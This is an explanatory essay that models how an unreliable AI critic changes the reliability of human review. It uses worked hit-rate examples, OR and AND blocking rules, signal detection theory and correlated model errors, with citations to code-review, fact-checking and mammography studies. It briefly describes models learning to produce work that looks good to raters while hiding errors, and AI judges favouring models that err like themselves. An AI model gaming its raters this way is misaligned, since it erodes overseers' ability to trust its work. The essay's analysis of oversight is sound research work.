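# When an unreliable AI critic raises or lowers the reliability of human oversight

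## What does an AI critic add to human review, and what counts as reliability?

An AI critic is a model that reads a piece of work, such as a program, a summary or a factual answer, and reports possible flaws in it. Each report, or critique, is a claim that a particular part of the work is flawed, usually with a reason. A human reviewer still has to judge the work. Critics miss flaws and report flaws that are not there, so a critic can make the reviewer's judgment better or worse.

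Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer program with more than twenty billion installations, received a set of such critiques in May 2026. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that a scan of curl's source code with Mythos, an Anthropic model, listed five "Confirmed security vulnerabilities". The curl security team spent a number of hours checking them and confirmed one. Three described shortcomings that curl's documentation already covered, and the team judged the other to be an ordinary bug. The critic was therefore right about one of the five if only vulnerabilities count, and two if any real bug counts. The scan also found about twenty lesser bugs, with hardly any false positives, and Stenberg thinks curl is better for it. Whether those hours were well spent depends on what the same people would have found in the same time without the report, which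 the tally doesn't include.

### Why people who judge AI outputs want help

Developers rely on human judgement both to train a model and to decide whether to use its output. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard training method, people rate or compare a model's outputs, and training makes the highly rated kinds of output more likely. If the raters overlook an error, training rewards it. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) justified building critics on the grounds that a model may learn to produce work that looks good to people but contains errors they systematically miss. The problem may get worse as models improve, because the remaining mistakes are subtler, a point OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) made about ChatGPT.

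People miss a lot, even with time and experience. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors with a median of five years of Python experience spent around fifty minutes reviewing each piece of code. They caught fewer of the planted bugs than the AI critics did, including CriticGPT, a model trained for the job. People also make mistakes when checking facts. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), online workers checked sentences written by Google's Gemini models, and individual ratings were correct 75.1% of the time.

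Another problem is the volume of code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, argue that coding systems already produce more than people can oversee thoroughly. There are signs that people are giving code less attention as a result. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked how often people commented on proposed code changes in open-source AI projects on GitHub. By June 2026, comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of the early-2024 level for changes made with AI, and to 46% for changes made without it. Comment counts are only a rough proxy for attention, and since the rate fell for both groups, AI authorship can't fully explain the decline.

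The usual argument for using a fallible critic is that checking a claim takes less skill than coming up with it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues say that verifying a bug in code is easier than finding one. In an example OpenAI published, ChatGPT had written a function that should open files only inside a directory called "/safedir", and the function tested whether the file's path started with those characters. CriticGPT objected that a user could get around the test with a similarly named directory. A reviewer who had never thought of that can confirm it in a minute, because a path beginning "/safedir2" passes the test.

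Many critiques are harder to check than this one. McAleese and colleagues worried that contractors would struggle to validate obscure claims, and checking a claim about an unfamiliar software library may take as long as checking the original code.

A critic may also notice problems that human reviewers miss. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. In their accurate criticisms, the AI reviewers raised "a distinct 26% of issues no human raises". The study describes AI reviewers as complements to human ones, and curl also uses them that way.

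### Hits, false alarms and a running example

Suppose a reviewer judges 1,000 items, of which 100 are flawed, and either flags or approves each one. The base rate, p, is the share of all items that are flawed, here 0.10. The hit rate, h, is the share of flawed items that the reviewer flags, here 0.60. The false alarm rate, f, is the share of sound items that the reviewer flags, here 0.05. Working alone, the reviewer catches 60 flawed items, misses 40, and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 sound items.

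Precision is the share of flags that are correct. For the reviewer it is 60 out of 105, or 57%. In general:

precision = p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

A critic has the same two rates, a hit rate c and a false alarm rate g. The example uses a strong critic with c = 0.70 and a weak one with c = 0.45, both with g = 0.20. All these figures are invented, and simple enough to work through by hand.

| | Human alone | Strong critic alone | Weak critic alone |
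|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| False alarm rate | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Flaws caught, of 100 | 60 | 70 | 45 |
| Flaws missed | 40 | 30 | 55 |
| Sound items wrongly flagged, of 900 | 45 | 180 | 180 |
| Precision | 57% | 28% | 20% |
| Accuracy | 91.5% | 79.0% | 76.5% |

The precision figures are low, even for a critic that wrongly flags only one sound item in five, because there are nine sound items for every flawed one. At that ratio, even a modest false alarm rate produces more false alarms than correct flags. The same strong critic would have a precision of 78% on a test set in which half the items are flawed, but only about 3% on work in which 1% are flawed. A team that measures precision on code full of planted bugs should therefore expect a much lower figure on ordinary code.

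The reviewer in this example adopts 90% of correct critiques (a = 0.90) and 20% of false ones (b = 0.20). The example also assumes that a critic makes at most one critique per item, and that any critique of a flawed item names the real flaw. Either assumption can fail in practice. For instance, a critic can object to a flawed program for a reason unrelated to its bug, and a reviewer who refutes that reason may then approve the program.

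### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Reliable review means stopping flawed items and letting sound ones through. Either is easy alone, since a reviewer can catch every flaw by rejecting everything or avoid every false alarm by approving everything, but doing both is hard. Accuracy, the share of all items judged correctly, combines the two in one number.

In the running example, a reviewer who approves all 1,000 items without reading them is 90% accurate. The human who reads them catches 60 flaws but raises 45 false alarms, and is 91.5% accurate, a gain of only 1.5 points. The strong critic finds more flaws than this human, but its accuracy is well below that of the reviewer who reads nothing.

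The same thing happens with real data. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compared two AI judges on 1,000 items from a safety test, 83 of which were violations. One judge caught 63 violations and wrongly flagged 133 acceptable items. The other caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. The second judge had the higher accuracy, 0.90 to 0.85, although it missed 36 violations and the first missed only 20.

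Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy instead, which is the average of the hit rate and the share of sound items passed. It does not change with the base rate, so it suits their purpose of comparing how often different models misbehave. For deciding which items to release, though, it still assumes a fixed trade-off between missed flaws and false alarms. It gives a percentage point of hit rate the same weight as a percentage point of false alarm rate. In the running example, a point of hit rate is one item and a point of false alarm rate is nine, so a missed flaw counts as much as nine wrongly flagged items. That weight might be about right for a security hole but far too high for a clumsy sentence in a summary.

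It seems better to state openly how much harm each kind of error does. If a missed flaw does harm M and a wrongly flagged sound item does harm B, the human alone, with 40 missed flaws and 45 false alarms, does total harm of 40M + 45B. An arrangement that catches more flaws with no extra false alarms is an improvement whatever the values of M and B. One that catches ten more flaws but wrongly flags thirty more sound items is an improvement only if a missed flaw does more than three times as much harm as a false alarm.

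*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies signal detection theory, the study of how observers tell a signal from noise, to the human monitoring of AI systems. The theory distinguishes a reviewer's sensitivity, which is how well they can tell flawed work from sound work, from their criterion, which is how much evidence of a problem they need before they object. A reviewer with a lower criterion catches more flaws and raises more false alarms, even if their sensitivity is unchanged.

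Two experiments from 2026 suggest how easily the criterion can move unnoticed. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five AI overseers accept or reject restaurant recommendations, some with a planted error, and varied how detailed an account of the supposed checking came with each one. Across the overseers the hit rate stayed between 99% and 100%. In the most susceptible overseer, meanwhile, the false alarm rate rose from 58% to 96% as the accounts grew longer. Anyone tracking only caught errors would have seen a flawless inspector. (The evidence against each bad recommendation was always on the screen, so the high hit rate tells us little about hidden errors.)

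Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found something similar in people. Their 290 participants judged whether a given theme was present in a set of sixteen words, either alone or with a simulated AI assistant that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who saw the AI's recommendations needed less evidence before they said yes, which changed the mix of errors they made in a way that comparing accuracy alone would have missed.

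### Compared with whom?

When a team that already has a human reviewer is considering adding an AI critic, the baseline is the same person judging the same kind of items in the same total time without the critic. Comparing the critic with a perfect reviewer can make it look useless, and comparing it with no review at all can make it look impressive, but neither comparison helps the team decide. In OpenAI's 2022 experiment, people who saw AI critiques of deliberately misleading summaries spotted the intended flaw 45% of the time, which is low in absolute terms but higher than the 27% for a control group without critiques.

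The comparison has to account for time because reviewers need time to read and check critiques. If assisted reviewers work longer, they may catch some problems because of the extra time rather than the critic. The tool's design alone can change how long reviewers take. Benk and Miller's participants averaged 28.9 seconds per decision with a plain recommendation and 48.5 seconds when they explored the evidence without one. In the running example, the reviewer achieves h = 0.60 and f = 0.05 in the hours available, and a reviewer with a critic gets no extra time.

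The accuracy of unassisted reviewers can also change over time. Jain and colleagues measured unassisted raters at 75.1% accuracy in their first round and 82.7% in a later one, after the pool had more practice. A team that compared this month's assisted reviewers with last year's unassisted ones could therefore credit the critic with gains that came from practice. Partly for this reason, Jain and colleagues ran a fresh unassisted group when they compared nine forms of assistance.

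### A vote, a claim or a filter

How much a critic's mistakes matter depends on what the team does with its output.

A critic can vote alongside the human, with each giving a verdict on the item and a fixed rule combining the two. Nobody examines the critic's reasons, so the rule treats the strong critic's 180 false alarms the same way as its 70 hits.

A critic can instead supply a claim for a person to check, which Jain and colleagues call rater assistance. The reviewer reads the critique, looks at the work and decides whether the objection holds. The acceptance rates a and b matter here because a false critique always takes some attention, but it produces a wrong decision only if the reviewer believes it. The argument about easy checking supports this role but not a bare vote, which gives the reviewer nothing to check.

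The critic can also act as a filter that decides what the person sees. Jain and colleagues tested a version of this with an AI fact-checker that also produced a confidence score. The AI's rating stood where its confidence was above 0.62, and the remaining 280 of 1,918 sentences went to people. Filtering saves a great deal of labour, but nobody corrects the filter's mistakes on the items it holds back. If the reviewer in the running example saw only the items flagged by the strong critic, they would read 250 items instead of 1,000, and 30 flaws would never reach them. With the weak critic, 55 flaws would never reach them. That is more than the 40 the reviewer misses when working alone, even before counting any they miss among the flagged items.

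A critic that suits one role may suit another poorly. Trębacz and colleagues, who built OpenAI's automated code reviewer, accept oversensitive checks when the output is used only for training. For critiques that engineers will read, they chose to catch fewer problems in exchange for fewer false alarms, reasoning that people stop using a noisy tool.

A critic's role can also change without anyone deciding that it should. OpenAI's reviewer comments on 36% of the code changes written entirely by its Codex coding agent, and those comments are claims for a person to check. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. The critic would become a filter if engineers then skimmed the 64% of changes that received no comments.

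## Should one objection be enough to block, or should both have to object?

If the critic and the human each give a verdict, the team needs a rule for the items on which they disagree. The OR rule blocks an item if either objects, and the AND rule blocks it only if both do. In the running example, the human alone catches 60% of the flaws and passes 95% of the sound items. With the strong critic and the OR rule, the team catches 88% of the flaws but passes only 76% of the sound items. With the AND rule, it passes 99% of the sound items but catches only 42% of the flaws.

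### Two descriptions of one rule

Teams often describe the OR rule in words that make it sound like the AND rule. For example, "We release code only if the critic and the engineer both approve it" describes the OR rule, because an objection from either one blocks the release. "One approval is enough" describes the AND rule, because both reviewers must object to block an item.

The two descriptions of the OR rule also lead to different calculations. For detection, the human catches 60% of flaws and the critic catches 70% of the rest, so together they catch 88%. For approval, the human passes 95% of sound items and the critic passes 80% of those, so 76% of sound items are approved. Both calculations are correct, and both are needed to judge whether to add a second reviewer.

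Other fields have their own names for these rules. In medical testing, *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) lists "believe the positive" as another name for the OR rule and "believe the negative" for the AND rule. In economics, *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) studies organisations whose members sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it, so one objection blocks it. In a polyarchy, any one person can approve a project, so a project that the first person rejects can still go ahead if the second accepts it. Hierarchies therefore accept fewer bad projects than polyarchies but reject more good ones.

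With more than two voters, a rule can also require some number of objections between one and all. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) examines how much agreement a committee should require, and how large it should be given that each extra evaluation uses resources. A recent study with AI voters suggests that the right amount of agreement depends on whether the voters lean towards approving or rejecting. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), Jain, Ahmed and colleagues had fourteen models judge AI-written feedback on high-school students' faulty Python programs. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Letting any four judges veto raised that to 30.9%, while 95.5% of the valid feedback still passed. Giving a minority of objectors more power therefore makes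 sense when voters approve too readily, though the team needed human labels to find that four was the right number.

### The formulas

The figures for the running example assume that the human and the critic err independently. This means the critic is as likely to catch a flaw the human missed as one the human caught, and is no more likely to flag a sound item when the human flags it too. Real critics and reviewers often miss the same flaws, and then the OR rule catches fewer flaws than the formula gives. Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025) derive the same formulas for medical tests in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*. They note that people usually assume independence because it simplifies the mathematics and because manufacturers rarely report how their tests depend on one another.

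Under the OR rule a flaw escapes only if both reviewers miss it, and a sound item gets through only if neither raises a false alarm:

OR hit rate = 1 − (1 − h)(1 − c) = 1 − 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.88

OR false alarm rate = 1 − (1 − f)(1 − g) = 1 − 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.24

Under the AND rule both have to object, so the rates multiply directly:

AND hit rate = h × c = 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42

AND false alarm rate = f × g = 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01

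| | Human alone | OR, strong critic | AND, strong critic | OR, weak critic | AND, weak critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws caught, of 100 | 60 | 88 | 42 | 78 | 27 |
| Sound items wrongly blocked, of 900 | 45 | 216 | 9 | 216 | 9 |
| Precision | 57% | 29% | 82% | 27% | 75% |
| Accuracy | 91.5% | 77.2% | 93.3% | 76.2% | 91.8% |

As long as both reviewers do better than chance, the OR rule always catches more flaws and blocks more sound items than either reviewer alone, while the AND rule always catches fewer flaws and blocks fewer sound items. The AND rule is more accurate here, again because most items are sound. The OR rule has low precision, but 98.3% of the items it approves are sound, compared with 95.5% for the human alone.

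### How bad does a miss have to be?

Suppose again that a missed flaw does harm M and a wrongly blocked sound item does harm B. What the critic adds under the OR rule is its objections to items that the human has passed. The human misses 40 flaws, and the strong critic catches 70% of them, or 28. The human also passes 855 sound items, and the critic objects to 20% of those, or 171. The OR rule therefore does less harm than the human alone if 28M is greater than 171B, which means that a miss must cost more than about 6.1 false alarms. In general, the OR rule is better if:

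p(1 − h)c × M > (1 − p)(1 − f)g × B

Catching the 42 flaws that both reviewers catch doesn't make the critic more useful, because the human would have stopped them anyway. A critic's overall record can therefore make it look more useful than it is. In this example, 28% of the strong critic's flags are correct overall, but only 14% are correct on items the human has passed.

The OR rule is much harder to justify when flawed items are rare. If 1% of items are flawed instead of 10%, the critic adds fewer than three catches and about 188 false alarms per thousand items. A miss then has to be about 67 times as bad as a false alarm before the OR rule is worth using.

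For the AND rule the trade runs the other way. The critic fails to back up 30% of the human's 60 correct objections, so 18 more flaws escape. It also fails to back up 80% of the human's 45 false alarms, which releases 36 sound items. The AND rule is better than the human alone if:

(1 − p)f(1 − g) × B > p × h(1 − c) × M

Here that means a miss must be less than twice as bad as a false alarm. At a base rate of 1%, the limit rises to 22 times as bad, so requiring both to object may be reasonable when the work is nearly always sound, even though it looks reckless when errors are common.

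If a miss is between 2 and 6.1 times as harmful as a false alarm, the human alone does less harm than either rule. With the weak critic, that range widens to between about 1.1 and 9.5. Letting the strong critic decide alone is never the best choice in this example, whatever the relative harm of misses and false alarms. This fits a general result that Böttcher and colleagues cite. For two tests that both beat chance, the only efficient options are the OR rule, the AND rule and one of the two tests by itself.

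B depends on what happens to a blocked item. B is large if blocking throws away a week of work. If blocking only sends the item to someone for another look, B may be a few minutes of that person's time, and the OR rule becomes much more attractive as a first step.

### Better judgement or just more suspicion?

A reviewer can also catch more flaws by lowering their criterion, so it is worth asking whether the critic adds anything that a more suspicious reviewer couldn't do alone. Signal detection theory measures sensitivity with d′ ("d-prime"). It imagines that each item gives the reviewer some amount of evidence of a problem. The evidence follows one bell curve for sound items and another, further along the scale, for flawed ones. The reviewer objects when the evidence passes their criterion, or threshold, and d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations.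 It can be calculated from the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z turns a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of zero means guessing.

The human in the running example has a d′ of about 1.90, the strong critic 1.37 and the weak critic 0.72. Combining the human and the strong critic under the OR rule gives about 1.88, almost the same as the human alone, so the rule mostly moves the threshold here. Under this model, a human who lowered their own threshold until they wrongly flagged 24% of sound items would also catch about 88% of flaws without any critic.

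With the weak critic, the OR rule gives a d′ of only 1.48, so the team would do better to ask its human reviewer to be more suspicious instead. With the strong critic, the AND rule gives a d′ of 2.12, which improves on the human alone. A human working alone who flagged only 1% of sound items would catch about 33% of flaws, while the AND rule catches 42% at the same rate of false alarms.

The model assumes, unrealistically, that a reviewer has at least a faint sense of every flaw and could catch more flaws by being more suspicious. Someone who has never thought about similarly named directories has no sense of the "/safedir" bug, so lowering their threshold for objecting would mostly produce objections to other things.

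Neither rule makes the best use of a vote. A better approach is for the human to treat the critic's verdict as one more piece of evidence, and to demand less evidence of their own when the critic objects and more when it doesn't. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated how much this could achieve when the aid gives only a yes or a no. For a human with sensitivity d′(H) and an aid with sensitivity d′(A), the best combined value is approximately:

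d′(best) = √( d′(H)² + d′(A)² − 0.3 × d′(H) × d′(A) )

This comes to about 2.17 for the strong critic, up from 1.90, and about 1.93 for the weak critic, a gain that hardly justifies the effort. Meyer and Kuchar found that the gain is largest when the human and the aid are about equally good. They think their figures are probably too high, because the calculation assumes the two have independent information.

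People also rarely do that well. A reviewer who gives a poor aid too much weight can do worse than they would alone. In the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review, people tended to give useless aids too much weight and good ones too little. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), 127 people did a detection task with and without an aid, and their aided performance fell furthest short of the best possible when the aid was most reliable.

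### A critic tuned on its own may be tuned wrongly

Developers usually choose a critic's threshold based on the critic's own hits and false alarms. In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) analysed alarms whose reports a person checks, such as those in cockpits and power-plant control rooms. They showed that the best setting for the alarm alone is not the best setting for the alarm and the person together.

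The same thing can happen in the running example. Suppose a miss does as much harm as five false alarms, and count harm in false alarms. The strong critic alone, with 30 misses and 180 false alarms, does 330 units of harm. Its developers could make it stricter about when it objects, without changing its d′, so that it wrongly flags only 5% of sound items and catches 39% of flaws. Alone, the strict version is slightly worse, at about 350 units, but it is better when combined with the human under the OR rule. The human alone does 245 units of harm. Adding the original version raises that to 276, while adding the strict version lowers it to about 210. The human already catches most of the obvious flaws, so much of what the original version adds is false alarms.

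Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, state Sorkin and Woods's result more strongly, saying that a person with an alarm may do better than the person alone only when the false alarm rate is fairly low. But their own experiments partly suggest otherwise. Student pilots had to keep a simulated aircraft on target while an alarm warned of possible collisions. The alarm had a hit rate of 78% and a false alarm rate of 29% in the first experiment, and 91% and 47% in the second. With the second alarm, pilots complied less but judged conflicts more accurately and did better at the flying task. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that an alarm's misses can be harmful enough to justify extra false alarms. However, about half of the events in these experiments were real conflicts, so most alarms were still correct. A code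 reviewer who faces one flaw in ten items, or one in a hundred, can tolerate far fewer extra false alarms.

### When the reviewer can check the objection

So far the critic has only voted. In the human-decides arrangement, the critic shows its critiques to a reviewer, who also searches and who makes the decision. The reviewer adopts a share a of the correct critiques and a share b of the false ones. A flaw now escapes only if the reviewer misses it and the critic fails to get it across, either because the critic missed it too or because the reviewer rejected a correct critique. Sound items work the same way:

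hit rate = 1 − (1 − h)(1 − ca) = 1 − 0.40 × (1 − 0.70 × 0.90) ≈ 0.85

false alarm rate = 1 − (1 − f)(1 − gb) = 1 − 0.95 × (1 − 0.20 × 0.20) ≈ 0.09

The reviewer catches about 85 flaws and wrongly blocks about 79 sound items. The OR rule would catch about three more flaws but raise about 137 more false alarms, so it is better only if a miss is at least roughly 49 times as bad as a false alarm. The formulas assume that having a critic doesn't make the reviewer search less carefully or drop their own objections when the critic raises none, but people often do both.

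The OR rule is the special case of these formulas in which the reviewer adopts all of the critic's objections (a = b = 1), and ignoring the critic is the case in which they adopt none. The critic is worth using only if a miss is bad enough relative to a false alarm, and the required ratio is the OR rule's ratio multiplied by b/a. With a at 0.90 and b at 0.20, a miss has to be only about 1.4 times as bad as a false alarm, instead of 6.1 times. At a base rate of 1%, it has to be about 15 times as bad, instead of 67.

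The combined d′ is about 2.40, which is higher than Meyer and Kuchar's limit of 2.17. That limit is for an aid that says only yes or no, so it doesn't apply to a critique, which tells the reviewer where to look and what to test. An item flagged by the strong critic has a 28% chance of being flawed. After the reviewer has checked the critique, the chance is about 64% if they adopted it and about 5% if they rejected it. A bare vote doesn't let the reviewer separate flagged items in this way. A reviewer who used the strong critic's votes perfectly would catch about 80% of flaws and wrongly block about 9% of sound items, according to the formulas in *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* with a miss counted as heavily as five false alarms. With critiques they can check, the reviewer catches 85% at about the same false alarm rate.

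All of this depends on a being well above b. If the reviewer accepts half of the critiques whether or not they are correct, they catch 74% of flaws and wrongly block 14.5% of sound items, and d′ falls to 1.70, below what the human achieves alone. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (Lehner, Mullin and Cohen, 2013) gives a similar example. A person who is right 60% of the time gets advice from an aid that is right 70% of the time, and at least one of them is right in 88% of cases. But if the person accepts half of the advice at random, and has so little time left after rejecting the rest that they are right in only 40% of those cases, their overall accuracy is 55%, lower than without the aid. If they accept 70% of the good advice and 30% of the bad, they reach 66%, which is better than working alone but still below the aid's 70%. Considering a critic's advice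 therefore seems worthwhile only for someone who has some way of telling when it is wrong.

The clearest real example of both effects comes from medicine. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, two radiologists and an AI system each read the mammograms of 55,581 women in Stockholm, without seeing one another's verdicts. If any of the three flagged an examination, two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman for further tests. Because all three read the same images, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) could compare what different combinations of readers would have found.

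| Who reads first | Examinations flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| The AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

Every combination uses the OR rule, under which one flag is enough. Adding the AI to the two radiologists found 19 more cancers and flagged 1,879 more examinations of women without a cancer diagnosis, or about 99 for each extra cancer. The discussion removed most of these false flags, so only 68 more women without cancer were recalled, fewer than four for each extra cancer. The extra flags might have been hard to justify if each had meant an automatic recall. Replacing one radiologist with the AI produced more flags than the usual pair but fewer recalls.

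An AND rule would have required both the AI and at least one of the two radiologists to flag an examination. By subtraction, 1,264 examinations met that condition, including 227 of the cancers. The rule would have cut the radiologists' flags by more than two thirds and missed 23 of the cancers they found.

The discussion could probably work better than it did in the trial. The radiologists could see which reader had raised the flag, and they recalled fewer than 5% of the women whom only the AI had flagged. Dembrower and colleagues suspect that knowing two colleagues had seen nothing made the radiologists more likely to dismiss those cases. Some of the women they dismissed may have had cancer that the trial didn't detect, since only recalled women could have a biopsy. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, a later analysis by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, found that recalled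 women were more likely to have cancer if the AI had flagged them than if a radiologist had. That could mean that the AI's flags were better, or that the radiologists needed more evidence before acting on them.

### Chains

Sometimes the second reviewer sees only part of the work, depending on what the first one decided. Böttcher and colleagues show that, if errors are independent, this changes the amount of work but leaves the error rates the same as if both had read everything. If the strong critic goes first under the OR rule, the human can skip the 250 items it blocked and read the other 750. Under the AND rule, the human needs to read only the 250 that the critic flagged.

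Many teams are tempted to build the AND version, a filter in which the reviewer only rules on the critic's critiques. The rates at each step multiply, so the chain catches a share ca of the flaws and wrongly blocks a share gb of the sound items. With the strong critic, it catches 63 flaws and wrongly blocks 36 sound items. Both figures are slightly better than those of the human who reads all 1,000 items alone, and the filter takes a quarter of the reading, so it isn't always a bad idea. But the same reviewer would catch 85 flaws by also searching every item, and with the weak critic the chain catches only about 40.

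The flaws that a filter holds back are a known problem in medical testing too. Fanshawe and colleagues point out that a poor first test can spoil a sequence even when the last test is excellent. *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* applies the point to text. A model that decides which papers human reviewers will read has to find every relevant one. The study treats combining the model's decisions with a human's as the more conservative choice.

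A chain can also send on the uncertain cases instead of the flagged ones. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested ways of detecting made-up or garbled references in scientific papers. One arrangement let OpenAI's GPT-5.1 consult a rule-based reference checker whenever it chose. Models with this kind of access tended to flag a reference as soon as a single lookup found no match, which is the OR rule applied to lookups. This arrangement caught 98% of the bad references but also flagged 47% of the good ones. In another arrangement, the checker went first and passed only the references it was unsure about to GPT-5.1. That caught 97% of the bad references and flagged 4% of the good ones. Kim and colleagues developed the checker alongside the test, so they treat its results as a best case, but both arrangements used the same model and checker.

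Success rates also multiply when each reviewer does a different part of the job. Suppose the strong critic checks a program for security flaws and the human checks its logic. If the program has one flaw of each kind, the chance that they catch both is 0.70 × 0.60, or 42%. Neither reviewer checks the other's part, so the critic can't catch the flaws that the human misses.

Correcting an error also takes two steps that must both succeed: finding it and fixing it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated the review of payments in SNAP, the American food-assistance programme. The AI flagged 80% of the errors it could detect, and reviewers corrected 80% of those, so 64% of the detectable errors were corrected. If either rate falls to 60%, that share drops to 48%. When staff reviewed only AI-flagged cases, 17 jurisdictions then reached the study's target, whichever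 rate had fallen. When staff also did ordinary reviews of unflagged cases, 25 reached it with the weaker AI and 24 with the weaker reviewers.

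## What if the critic and the human miss the same flaws?

Under the OR rule, the human and the strong critic together catch 88% of flaws if their misses overlap only by chance. The human misses 40 flaws in 100 and the critic misses 30. If the critic catches all 40 that the human misses, together they catch every flaw. If the critic's 30 misses all fall among the human's 40, together they catch 70%, no more than the critic alone. The hit rates are the same in both cases, so a team can't use them to work out how much the critic adds.

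The usual measure of overlap is the correlation between misses, ρ. It is zero if the two reviewers miss the same flaws only as often as chance predicts, and positive if they do so more often. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two AI judges both accept the same false claim. For a human and a critic it becomes:

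share missed by both = (1 − h)(1 − c) + ρ × √( h(1 − h) × c(1 − c) )

The first term is the share of flaws that both reviewers would miss if their errors were independent, here 12%. With a correlation of 0.5, the second term adds about 11 percentage points, so 23% of flaws get past both reviewers and the OR rule catches the other 77%.

| Correlation between misses | Flaws missed by both, of 100 | Flaws caught under the OR rule | Human's 40 misses that the critic catches | False alarms a miss must outweigh |
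|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.53 (lowest possible) | 0 | 100 | 40 | 4.3 |
| 0 | 12 | 88 | 28 | 6.1 |
| 0.3 | 19 | 81 | 21 | 8.0 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 77 | 17 | 10.2 |
| 0.80 (highest possible) | 30 | 70 | 10 | 17.1 |

The last column shows how bad a miss has to be before the OR rule does less harm than the human alone, assuming that false alarms are still independent. If false alarms overlap too, the critic adds fewer than the 171 new ones expected under independence, but it still adds at least 135, because it raises 180 and the human raises only 45.

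Overlapping misses help the AND rule, because two reviewers who miss the same flaws also catch the same flaws. At a correlation of 0.5, the rule catches 53% of flaws instead of 42%. When the human reviewer checks the critic's critiques and decides, the same correlation lowers the share of flaws caught from 85% to about 75%. Even 75% may be optimistic, because it assumes that the reviewer adopts 90% of correct critiques about flaws they missed, and a critique is easier to accept when it points to something the reviewer has already seen.

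### Why two reviewers miss the same flaws

Some flaws are harder to see than others, and that alone makes the human's and the critic's misses correlated. Suppose half of the flaws are easy and half are hard. The human catches 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, and the strong critic catches 95% and 45%, so their overall hit rates are still 60% and 70%. Even if they err independently within each group, the OR rule now catches only 80.5% of all flaws, and the correlation between their misses is about 0.33.

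Reviewers may also miss the same flaws because they look at the same information. Elvers and Elrif (1997), in *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, tested this by having people monitor a system for abnormal states with the help of an automated alarm. The person's information and the alarm's were dependent, partly independent or fully independent. The more dependent the information, the worse the person and alarm together were at telling abnormal states from normal ones. The alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks, especially when the information was more dependent, which Elvers and Elrif thought was probably closer to real life.

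Using several different models doesn't necessarily help if they all read the same evidence. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, cites an experiment with 2,880 scenarios in which models that voted on the same evidence approved 62.9% of risky proposals, compared with 22.9% when they had independent sources. A critic that reads the same code change as the human reviewer resembles the models that shared evidence.

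An AI critic can also check material that people don't. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, several of the scientists who assessed reviews of Nature-family papers were impressed that the AI reviewers had read the underlying code. One wrote that a human reviewer "would not open up the raw code to find this out". Another checked an AI reviewer's point by asking Claude Code, an AI coding tool. That check is weaker than it looks if the two models tend to make the same mistakes.

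### How alike are language models?

When a model wrote the work, a critic with the same gaps in its knowledge will also miss the flaws those gaps caused. This is a concern for OpenAI's deployed code reviewer, which uses the same model as the code's author.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often, even after controlling for shared developers and designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found the same trend among 130 models when comparing each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers. It also found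 that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy.

The tendency of more capable models to share more errors is worrying, but multiple-choice tests may exaggerate it. If the answer key is wrong, two good models will both give the right answer and both be marked wrong. As models improve, bad keys could account for a larger share of their measured errors.

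A critic that only flags or passes an item raises a simpler question, which is how often models are wrong on the same items. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge, among other tasks, whether one sentence followed from another. On the main set of 1,000 items, the average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

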